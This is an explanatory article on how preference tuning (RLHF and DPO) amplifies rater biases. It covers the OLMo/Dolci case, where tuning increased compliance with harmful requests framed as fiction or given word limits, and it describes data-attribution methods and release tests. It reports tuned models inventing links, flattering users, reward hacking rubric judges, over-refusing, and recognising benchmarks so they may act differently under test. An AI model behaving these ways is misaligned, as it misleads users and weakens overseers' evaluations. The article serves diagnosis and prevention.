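# How preference tuning goes wrong, and what to test before releasing a model

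## How preference tuning works and why it magnifies small biases

Preference tuning is a stage in training a language model. A paid worker, a user or another AI model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The method helped make ChatGPT a success, and it produces much of the manner that users recognise in an assistant, such as its warmth and frequent use of lists.

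The weakness of preference tuning is that its data record which of two answers won but not why. If the winners also tend to be longer or more agreeable, training increases length and agreeableness along with the quality the developers wanted. Even if raters lean only mildly toward these traits, training can increase them far beyond the raters' own preferences. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users.

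### From imitation to comparison

A language model is first trained to predict text. In an example from The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and fragments of calendar pages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains this predictor to answer questions. Developers write or collect good answers, and the model learns to imitate them word by word. But good answers are expensive to write, and SFT penalizes all deviations from them equally. Sharma, in *The Post-Training Frontier*, a 2026 Stanford lecture, points out that it penalizes the model as much for calling a fantasy series a musical as for calling it an adventure show. Some requests, such as one for a story about a dog and a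 grasshopper, also have no single right answer to imitate.

Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so developers collect judgements. They ask for comparisons because raters are poor at giving scores. In Sharma's example, a summary of an earthquake report might get 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that both answers may be wrong, since the chosen one only has to be better than the other. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a plain win or loss before training.

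### The route through a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first converts the pairs into a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B on prompt x depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

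The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The formula can also be used in reverse, to compute the reward difference that would explain how often one kind of answer wins.

Developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt would leave the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 7 can only be interpreted relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

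In the last step the model being tuned, which engineers call the policy, writes answers to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as follows:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, y is an answer it writes to prompt x, and E is an average over prompts and answers. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, as the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Developers include the penalty because the reward model learned from answers like the reference model's, so its scores become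 less reliable as the policy drifts away from them. The penalty also preserves some variety in the policy's answers.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives line by line. Dividing by β and gathering the terms turns the problem into one of matching the policy to a target, namely the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β). Once scaled to add up to 1, the target is itself a probability distribution. The task is then to make the KL divergence between the policy and this target as small as possible, and that divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two are equal. Hence

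π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Each answer keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The reward sits in the exponent, divided by β, and nearly everything that follows comes from that fact.

### The direct route

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can read the solution in reverse. If the best policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the best policy: it equals β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the prompt term, which both answers share, cancels. What remains contains only the probabilities that two language models assign to two known answers, and a computer can calculate those directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the resulting loss, the quantity that training drives down:

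L = −E[log σ(β·log(π_θ(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)))]

In this formula, π_θ is the policy with adjustable weights θ, y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected answers to prompt x, and E is now an average over the pairs in the dataset. The reference model and β have the same roles as before. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

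DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no new answers during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue. In the ideal case both methods reach the same optimum, but DPO can learn only from answers collected beforehand, whereas RLHF scores new answers as the policy changes. Lambert puts DPO's best achievable performance slightly lower for that reason.

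The meaning of β varies between papers, which can cause mistakes when comparing them with a training configuration. Some papers apply β to the reward instead of the penalty, so a large value means a weak penalty. Below, a larger β always keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

### Its place in 2026

Preference tuning now shares the later stages of training with a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result or running tests on code. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a recipe that combines the two. The larger model, Super, went through SFT, both kinds of reinforcement learning, and then a stage in which it learned from several specialist teacher models. In the first round of that stage, the teacher trained by RLHF handled 20% of the prompts, the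 teacher for agentic tasks 35%, and the teacher for reasoning 25%. The RLHF teacher's share rose to 30% in the second round, which aimed partly at chat quality. The smaller model, Lightning, received only SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Human raters are still part of the process. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. But AI models do much of the judging. According to Lambert, most modern DPO runs use preferences supplied by a strong model. The leading companies have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI models.

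Checkable tasks remove one reason for the KL penalty, since a test suite stays accurate when the policy drifts. None of the five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used one. Many useful tasks cannot be checked this way, so developers often ask an AI judge to grade answers against a written list of criteria. The list is still a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality developers want. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that with a weak judge, the training score kept rising while the score from a stronger panel levelled off.

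### How a 65% lean becomes a habit

As a hypothetical example, a reference model ends 10% of its answers with a cheerful line that has nothing to do with their quality. Raters mildly prefer the line. When two answers differ only in whether they include it, raters pick the one that does 65% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.65/0.35), so the closing line adds about 0.62 to an answer's reward. At the optimum, tuning multiplies the probability of every answer with the line by exp(0.62/β) relative to the same answer without it. The odds of seeing the line start at 10 to 90 and grow by that factor. The table shows the resulting share of answers that contain the line, with a second column for raters who are almost indifferent.

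| β | Share of answers with the feature, raters favour it 65% of the time | Same, raters favour it 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 45% |

The multiplier is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the odds of the feature grow by a factor of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, they grow by a factor of (0.65/0.35)^10, or about 490. The model then almost always writes a closing line, even though raters preferred one only 65% of the time.

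The same result is less surprising when the gain in reward is compared with the KL penalty. Moving from 10% to 71% raises average reward by about 0.38 and KL divergence by about 1.06. The penalty is β times the divergence, so at β = 0.2 it is 0.21, which is less than the gain in reward. At β = 1 it is 1.06, which outweighs the gain.

This bias would be hard to notice in the data. If developers draw both answers in each pair at random from the reference model, only 18% of pairs have the line in exactly one answer. Across the whole dataset, the line appears in 12.7% of chosen answers and 7.3% of rejected ones. A reviewer could easily dismiss that five-point gap, yet at β = 0.1 it is enough to make the tuned model include the line in nearly every answer.

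The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the feature is independent of everything else that earns reward, so its bonus adds to the rest. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use the same assumption to split a reward into a separate term for each trait. Real features are correlated. For example, a closing line makes an answer longer, which reduces the bonus if raters dislike length and increases it if they like length.

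The second assumption is that training reaches the optimum exactly. Real runs usually stop well before that point, because developers limit the number of steps and pick a checkpoint that scores well on other tests. The reward model is fitted to a finite set of pairs, so it may capture only part of the raters' bias, or it may exaggerate it. Training also cannot change one of the network's habits without affecting its other behaviour. The proofs in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and the paper warns that such imperfections can alter the predicted effect. The 98% is therefore best read as the figure training moves towards, and it is a poor forecast of where a given run will stop.

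Experiments confirm this pull. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The favoured side became more dominant as training went on. The change carried over to topics left out of training and to answers in the models' own words, although the training used only multiple-choice questions. The training data were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment confirms the direction of the effect but doesn't test the figures in the table.

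The size of the shift also depends on how common a feature is before tuning. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the reference model's answers that have the feature. Preference tuning therefore can't amplify a habit that the reference model never shows. The shift is largest for habits that appear in some answers but not others, and a team can measure how often they appear before tuning begins.

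### Where a failure can enter

A bias can enter through the preference pairs, the learned reward or the optimisation. Fixing one of these may have no effect on a fault in another.

When comparing pairs of answers, raters lean towards agreeable answers, long answers, familiar formatting and even strong openings, and Lambert observes that labelling instructions often fail to mention such things. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake in the question. They do prove that a reward model can learn to favour agreement only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. The same applies to the closing line, where the 82% of pairs that match on the feature dilute the evidence.

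A small share of bad data can be enough to give a model an unwanted trait. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as formality and overconfidence in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They rewrote the example answers for 5% of the SFT prompts and made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with the trait present in the chosen answer and absent from the rejected one. Training instilled each of the five traits they tried. Because they altered both stages, the result does not show what changing 5% of the preference pairs would do alone.

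The learned reward can be wrong even where the raters were right, because it is estimated from a limited number of comparisons but has to score millions of possible answers. Shapira and colleagues measured one such fault in public reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The answers that endorsed the error had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. A team can run this check before tuning starts, since it needs only the reward model and some written or generated answers. With DPO, the reward is implicit in the policy itself, so the fault first becomes visible in the tuned model.

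How far a flaw in the reward spreads depends on how strongly the reward is optimised. The same researchers split their prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreeing with the user's error or correcting it. They then used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. As n grew, agreement with the error became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. Stronger optimisation made the model more truthful where the reward was sound, so a stronger KL penalty limits the good effects of tuning as well as the bad.

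Whether tuning increases or reduces flattery can depend on the strength of the KL penalty. Under a strong penalty, the kind of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common. Under a weak penalty, the exponential gives enormous weight to the few answers with the highest rewards, so a handful of flattering ones can make flattery more common even if flattering answers score lower on average. A trial run with a strong penalty may therefore show flattery falling, while the full run with a weaker penalty makes it rise. Optimising any imperfect reward too far also risks overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality declines.

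## An open preference dataset that made models refuse less

OLMo is a family of language models from Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its training data, its recipes and copies of each model saved between training stages. Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3, contains 259,922 pairs. DPO on these pairs raised the models' scores on general benchmarks, but it also made them comply with more harmful requests, including some they had refused after SFT.

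Most companies keep their preference pairs secret, so outsiders can observe a failure like this one but cannot search the data for its cause. In its own account of the case, Ai2 (2026) stresses that researchers could read every chosen and rejected answer, change part of the pipeline and compare the result with the official checkpoints. They could therefore test whether particular pairs caused the failure.

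Dolci's labels come largely from a rule of thumb and an AI judge. The rule of thumb, called delta learning, takes the chosen answer from a small model and the rejected answer from an even smaller one, assuming that the larger model usually writes the better answer. The RLHF Book illustrates it with two Qwen 2.5 models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Size is a reasonable guide to quality, but the rule doesn't account for whether a request should be answered. If the larger model complies with a harmful request and the smaller one refuses, the rule marks compliance as the better answer. This is one plausible way for harmful pairs to enter such a dataset.

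Bhalla and colleagues measured the safety loss on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three were trained with DPO on Dolci, and the largest, a Llama model, on an older Ai2 collection of 337,000 pairs. The researchers compared each model before and after DPO on harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests that look dangerous. The models refused less often in all three groups. This is an improvement for the harmless requests, because it reduces over-refusal, which means declining requests that deserve an answer. But the models had become more willing to answer in general, including when they should have declined.

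### Tracing one failure to its training pairs

An earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, had a narrower version of the same fault. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced it to its source. Goodfire, where Bhalla and colleagues also work, is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. OLMo 2's preference dataset predates Dolci and contains 378,000 pairs.

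When a harmful request included an instruction about format, such as a word limit, the SFT checkpoint refused but the DPO checkpoint often complied. Without the format instruction, both refused. For one request to spread false information, the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of its answers when the prompt set a word limit and in none without one.

To measure the fault, Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts of this form from a public collection of real conversations, sampled 100 answers to each from both checkpoints, and had GPT-5-mini grade them. The share of harmful answers rose sharply from SFT to DPO, and rose even more in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. There was a similar increase on a separate set of more natural prompts.

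The next step was to find the pairs responsible. As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the content and style of what it has read. The researchers fed answers to the SFT model and averaged the activations over each answer. This gives one vector, a(x,y), for answer y to prompt x. They then computed two kinds of difference:

v = average of [a(x, y_DPO) − a(x, y_SFT)]

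score of a pair = cos(v, a(x, y_c) − a(x, y_r))

The vector v, which the researchers call a probe, describes how the DPO model's answers differ from the SFT model's on prompts that trigger the fault. The second line compares that change with the difference between the chosen and rejected answers in a training pair. Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A pair with a high score rewards the change the researchers observed in the model.

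They built v from 150 synthetic prompts that only the DPO model complied with, and only when the format instruction was present. To check v, they added it to the SFT model's activations as it generated responses. The SFT model began to comply with harmful requests that included a format instruction, but its answers to harmful requests without one hardly changed. The vector had therefore captured this fault rather than a general loss of caution.

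The highest-scoring pairs mostly concerned crude or sexual material, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. In each of the top five, the chosen answer complied and the rejected answer refused. The lowest-scoring pairs had the opposite pattern. In one, the chosen answer declined to write a sarcastic critique of inconsistencies in a children's television programme. The dataset thus rewarded compliance with some objectionable requests and refusal of some harmless ones.

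A high score does not prove that a pair caused the fault, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The table compares the results of their three changes with those of a model retrained on the original data.

| Change to the preference data | Cut in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more over-refusal |
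| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly more over-refusal, slightly worse at school mathematics |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

The 30,000 pairs make up about 8% of the data. Swapping their labels worked better than removing them because it gave the model examples of refusal. But swapping is riskier, since any pair that the method flagged by mistake now trains the model to prefer the worse answer.

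The third change relies on how Ai2 built the dataset. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote answers, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded answer became the chosen one, and the rejected answer was a random pick from the rest. Xiao and Aranguri looked for the models whose chosen answers appeared most often among the highest-scoring pairs. Removing four models is much less selective than the other changes, though its 84% figure looks like the best result. If all 20 models contributed equally, it would discard about 37% of the pairs. Different ranking methods also produced different sets of four models.

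Scoring all 378,000 pairs with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and cost roughly $30. A method based on training gradients cost about $320, and an AI judge that rated the toxicity of each answer cost $500. Both worked better than the probe when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. The $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find their 150 prompts, the researchers started with 8,000 candidates. For each one, they graded 100 answers with a format instruction and 100 without, from each of two checkpoints, for a total of 3.2 million answers. A team that already knows which prompts fail can skip most of this work.

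The method also needs a known fault to start from. Xiao and Aranguri found theirs because the prompts that triggered it shared an unusual format. They also grouped arbitrary prompts and training pairs by the similarity of their difference vectors, and two of the groups brought together harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. They do not claim that this technique alone would have revealed the effect of format instructions.

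### Predicting what training will amplify

Bhalla and colleagues try to find such problems before DPO begins. They use the SFT model that will be trained on a preference dataset to look for features that separate the dataset's chosen answers from its rejected ones.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a Llama 3.1 8B model that had completed SFT. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which in this case had about 65,000. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or a religious topic. Because single features can be very narrow, the researchers grouped features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters.

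They then ran every preference pair through the model and recorded which features appeared in each answer. Each feature in a cluster counts +1 if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score, u, is the average of these values over the cluster. For example, if four features in a cluster of ten appear only in the chosen answer and one appears only in the rejected answer, then u = (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3.

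The average score over the whole dataset would hide preferences that apply only to some topics. The researchers therefore sorted the pairs into 512 topic groups and computed, for each combination of group and feature cluster,

Δ = (average u inside the group) − (average u outside it)

A large positive Δ means that the labels favour the feature more strongly on this topic than elsewhere. Subtracting the outside average removes dataset-wide tendencies. For example, if chosen answers are usually longer, almost any feature is more likely to appear in them. The researchers kept only effects that had the same sign in both halves of the data. They grouped the topics without using information about which answer had won, because using it would have biased the result.

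To test the predictions, the researchers ran DPO and sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after. For each feature cluster, they compared the change predicted from the preference pairs with the change in the model's answers. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9). This figure describes features in answers to the same kind of prompt that the model trained on. It is not the share of unwanted behaviours that the method can predict, or an estimate of how often the tuned model will comply with harmful requests.

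A second version of the method first groups prompts with similar features, then looks for what distinguishes the chosen answers in each group. Its R² was lower, at 0.58. Many of the groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. This version still revealed the strangest problems in Dolci.

The first version linked the safety loss to pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. Many of these requests were disguised as fiction. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt describes an invented world without ethics and asks the model to play a character who breaks the law. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one declines. When a user asked about an illegal weapon modification, supposedly for a thriller, the SFT model refused, but the DPO model, tuned on this dataset, tried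 to help.

### Four ways to change what the model learns

Once a team has found an unwanted trait in its data, it can try to stop DPO from amplifying it. Bhalla and colleagues compared four methods:

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or the words within them, that reward the trait.
- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty for the trait from the reward: r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ·s(x,y), where s measures how strongly the answer shows the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty.
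- Activation steering adds the trait's direction to the model's activations during training, then removes it afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait. Users of the finished model never see that instruction.

The last two encourage the trait during training, which at first seems counterproductive. They work by giving the model another explanation for the labels. If the prompt already asks for exaggerated cheerfulness, a cheerful chosen answer is no evidence that the model should be cheerful everywhere.

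The DPO loss shows the effect in numbers. Bhalla and colleagues write the corrected version as

L = −E[log σ(β·Δ_θ + λ·ΔA)]

Here Δ_θ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss, and ΔA measures how much more strongly the chosen answer shows the trait than the rejected one. At the first step Δ_θ is zero, so without the correction the pair's weight in the update is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If λ·ΔA equals 2, the correction lowers the weight to 1 − σ(2) ≈ 0.12, about a quarter of its uncorrected value. If both answers show the trait equally, ΔA is zero and the correction doesn't change the pair's weight.

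Reward shaping gave the most consistent results on refusals. Across the four models, it tended to increase refusals of harmful requests without a matching increase for harmless ones, and it preserved much of the gain in general benchmark scores. Filtering can only remove examples that train the model to comply, whereas a larger λ can make the model refuse more harmful requests than training on the data alone would.

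The other methods worked less well. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals, and the researchers dropped it from this experiment. Steering towards refusal on the chosen answers weakened the model's internal representation of refusal. Steering on the rejected answers worked better. The researchers suggest that where the labels reward compliance, training pushes a model steered towards refusal to counteract the steering.

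### Habits that no one had thought to test

Some other problems in Dolci would be hard to anticipate. One group of prompts asked for resources on sensitive topics. After DPO, the model included many more links, and the researchers checked them by hand and found that almost all were invented. Links make an answer look well sourced, which is probably enough to win a comparison if the judge does not open them.

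Another group contained physics questions that sounded profound but made no sense. The SFT model responded neutrally, while the DPO model praised the user. General tests of sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes, showed little change, partly because the SFT model already scored high on them. A team relying on those tests would have missed the new behaviour.

The oddest cluster contained requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers described the scene in detail, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model readily wrote such stories. They do little harm, but probably no one at Ai2 wanted to encourage them or would have written a test for them.

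DPO also made the model better at naming the benchmark a question came from. A model that recognises a public safety test may answer it differently from an ordinary request.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to remove all four habits. Their best methods reduced each one on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and the model still invented more links than it had before DPO. Removing the fan-fiction pairs did not stop the model from becoming more willing to write such stories. The SFT data contained a much larger group of similar examples, so DPO could amplify a habit the model already had, and other pairs may have encouraged it indirectly.

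These results suggest that a team can find more problems than it can repair. They also come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method and is building it into Silico, a product for teams that train models.

### A check with planted traits

Nobody knows all the unwanted traits in a real dataset, so it is hard to tell whether a method works. Bhalla and colleagues therefore planted their own traits in about 5% of the SFT and DPO data. One was a tendency to mention goblins, a reference to a real tendency of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. After training, goblins appeared in about half of the model's answers to questions from a general benchmark suite.

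All four methods could reduce the planted traits substantially, though by varying amounts. The filtering here removed individual words, which suits a trait that depends on the word "goblin". It was less reliable for cheerfulness or formality, which affect a whole answer.

The experiment supports the claim that a team can suppress a trait it already knows about. It is weaker evidence that a team can discover traits it doesn't know about, because the researchers built their detector for each trait from examples written to display that trait. Goodfire reports that the full method also identified the goblins, but goblins are much easier to spot than praise for bad physics.

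The researchers had to plant the traits in both stages because some of them hardly ever occurred in the original model, which left DPO almost nothing to amplify. They note that a lower β and a higher learning rate could have instilled the traits through DPO alone, but would have reduced general ability.

### How far to trust a prediction

Researchers outside Goodfire confirmed the safety loss with a different method in July 2026. They tested successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other, then ranked 265 values by how strongly the model's answers favoured them. Values related to safety rose in the ranking during SFT and fell during DPO. They moved much less during the final stage, reinforcement learning with only verifiable rewards.

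The same group had less success using the difference between chosen and rejected answers to predict which values would rise or fall. Across a range of models and datasets, most forecasts were better than chance, but the researchers judged their results somewhat inconclusive. Many of the values rise and fall together with the model's general tendency to refuse, so a forecast can look accurate across dozens of values when it has predicted little more than a change in refusals.

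This is consistent with the R² of 0.9, which concerns feature clusters rather than values. Feature clusters are close to the wording of the answers, and Bhalla and colleagues tested them on prompts from the training data. Values are broader and appear in answers to questions that may have little in common with that data.

One of the failed forecasts was that training on a well-known harmlessness dataset would make OLMo safer, because the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. OLMo became less safe, because even the chosen answers were less safe than the ones it already wrote, and training moved it towards them. A method that compares only the two answers in a pair can't detect this problem. A team can check for it before training by sampling the SFT model's own answers to some of the prompts and comparing them with the chosen ones.

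Tracing finds a highest-scoring pair for every behaviour, even when no small group of pairs is responsible for it. Another team tried to filter several broad habits, such as assuring users that their feelings are valid, out of a reduced version of OLMo 3's SFT data. Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples was generally no more effective than removing examples at random. Refusal was the main exception, so the success with OLMo 2 may be partly due to the choice of behaviour. Teams should be cautious about applying the method to a general change in tone.

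### Reading a dataset without the model

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less compute and doesn't require access to the model's activations. It converts both answers in each pair into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and trains a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. A language model then writes a short description of each feature the autoencoder finds, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

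The researchers applied this to seven datasets. For each dataset, 32 features, about four of them active in any pair, captured roughly two thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. The feature descriptions leave out some of what drives the choices, but a person can read all 32 in a few minutes.

Refusals had the largest effect in data from LMArena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers read the pairs with the strongest refusals and found that the losing answer had often correctly declined a toxic request. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset whose raters judged harmlessness as well as helpfulness, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on contradictory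 labels.

Movva and colleagues then trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested whether it preferred safe answers. It picked the safe answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the figure rose to 46.2%, and performance in other areas did not measurably decline. Human votes can therefore produce the same fault as Dolci's automatic labels, but Movva and colleagues didn't test how a language model tuned with the reward model would behave.

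Removing bad pairs doesn't have to reduce general performance either. *When Data is the Algorithm*, a comparison of five open DPO datasets, used a reward model to check whether the preferred answer in each pair was the better one. The paper reports that a selection from all five, without the noisy and redundant pairs, beat the best single dataset on key benchmarks with 30% fewer pairs. But because a reward model did the checking, any bias it has will carry over into the cleaned data.

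### The test: refusals in both directions

A team can test for this failure by running the same harmful and harmless requests through the model before and after tuning. The team then compares how often each checkpoint complies with the harmful requests and declines the harmless ones.

An average of the two results can hide the problem, as in this hypothetical example:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
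|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 80% |
| Harmless requests answered | 88% | 96% |
| Average | 89% | 88% |

The average hardly moves, even though the model now complies with twice as many harmful requests. A team that tested only harmful requests would not notice a model refusing too much, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

A team can start with public benchmarks. Bhalla and colleagues used HarmBench for harmful requests and XSTest for over-refusal. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and includes unsafe requests for contrast. The researchers added a third set of plainly harmless requests, which can reveal a more general reluctance to answer. XSTest dates from 2023, so developers have had years to train on it, deliberately or by accident. DPO on Dolci also made the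 model better at recognising benchmarks. A team should therefore write new prompts and keep them out of the training data.

The OLMo failures suggest that the test should include each harmful request in plain form, with a format instruction, and set in fiction or presented as hypothetical. A test with only plain requests would have shown no problem in OLMo 2. The harmless set needs matching versions, such as an ordinary thriller scene, to catch a fix that makes the model refuse all dark fiction.

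Both checkpoints should run with the same system prompt and sampling settings. Each prompt needs several answers, since a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. The test also needs many prompts, which extra samples can't replace. If a model responds to each prompt the same way every time, a measured rate of 20% on 120 prompts has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, no matter how many answers the team samples. With 500 prompts, the margin is about 3.5 points. An AI model can grade the answers, but someone should check a sample by hand, especially answers that open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content.

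Failing this test should stop the release. The team should set separate limits in advance for the increase in harmful compliance and the increase in harmless refusals, and report the two increases separately. It should also read the prompts whose results changed most, because a new weakness to one kind of phrasing may barely affect the total, as with the word limits on OLMo 2.

If the model fails, the team should first check the pairs in which exactly one answer is a refusal. A classifier or an AI judge can find these easily, even before training starts. The team can then count how often the refusal was marked as worse on a harmful request and how often it was marked as better on a harmless one. If there are too many pairs to read, activation scores like those of Xiao and Aranguri can be used to put the most suspicious ones first. After correcting or removing the bad pairs, the team has to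 repeat the tuning and run both halves of the test again, because the repairs in the OLMo 2 experiment slightly increased over-refusal. Correct labels may still not be enough, because the DPO loss itself can make a model stop refusing even where the data marked refusal as correct.

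## Reward models that favour lists, length and jargon

Anyone reading Dolci's harmful pairs could see that the labels were wrong, but a reward model can also learn something false from labels that are each reasonable. For instance, careful answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so the reward model may start to reward length itself. The policy can then raise its score by padding its answers.

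In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models and AI judges for five such shortcuts: length, structure (lists and similar formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They counted an answer as vague if it touched on many aspects of a topic but said little about any of them. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five features.

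### Why correlation is not enough

Checking whether longer answers get higher scores doesn't reliably show whether a reward model favours length. If a reward model scores solutions to a mathematics problem only on whether they show correct working, reward will rise with length because working takes up space, even though length itself doesn't affect the score. Conversely, a reward model that does favour length may show no correlation if the long answers in the sample happen to ramble, because the penalty for rambling cancels out the bonus for length.

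A counterfactual pair is two answers with the same content that differ in one feature, such as length. If the reward model scores the longer answer higher, better content can't be the reason.

Each such pair took two rewrites. GPT-4o answered a query, then rewrote its answer to add the feature, for example by putting plain statements about exercise and blood pressure into medical terminology. It then rewrote the new version to remove the feature. The researchers compared these two rewrites rather than using the original answer, because rewriting also changes the phrasing and may drop a detail. Any general effect of rewriting was therefore present in both versions.

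The correction is imperfect, since a rewrite may change a second feature along with the first. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of short labelled topics and the specific one is ordinary prose. A reward model that scores lists highly might give the vague answer the higher score because of its layout. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be, probably through a copying error, so a team repeating the structure test would need to write its own prompt.

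### Two measures of bias

Write y′ for the version with the feature and y for the version without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which r(x,y′) > r(x,y)

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently

A reward model's skew has to be compared with the skew of human choices on the same pairs, because people may have good reasons to prefer a list and no level of skew is correct in itself. Miscalibration, by contrast, would ideally be zero.

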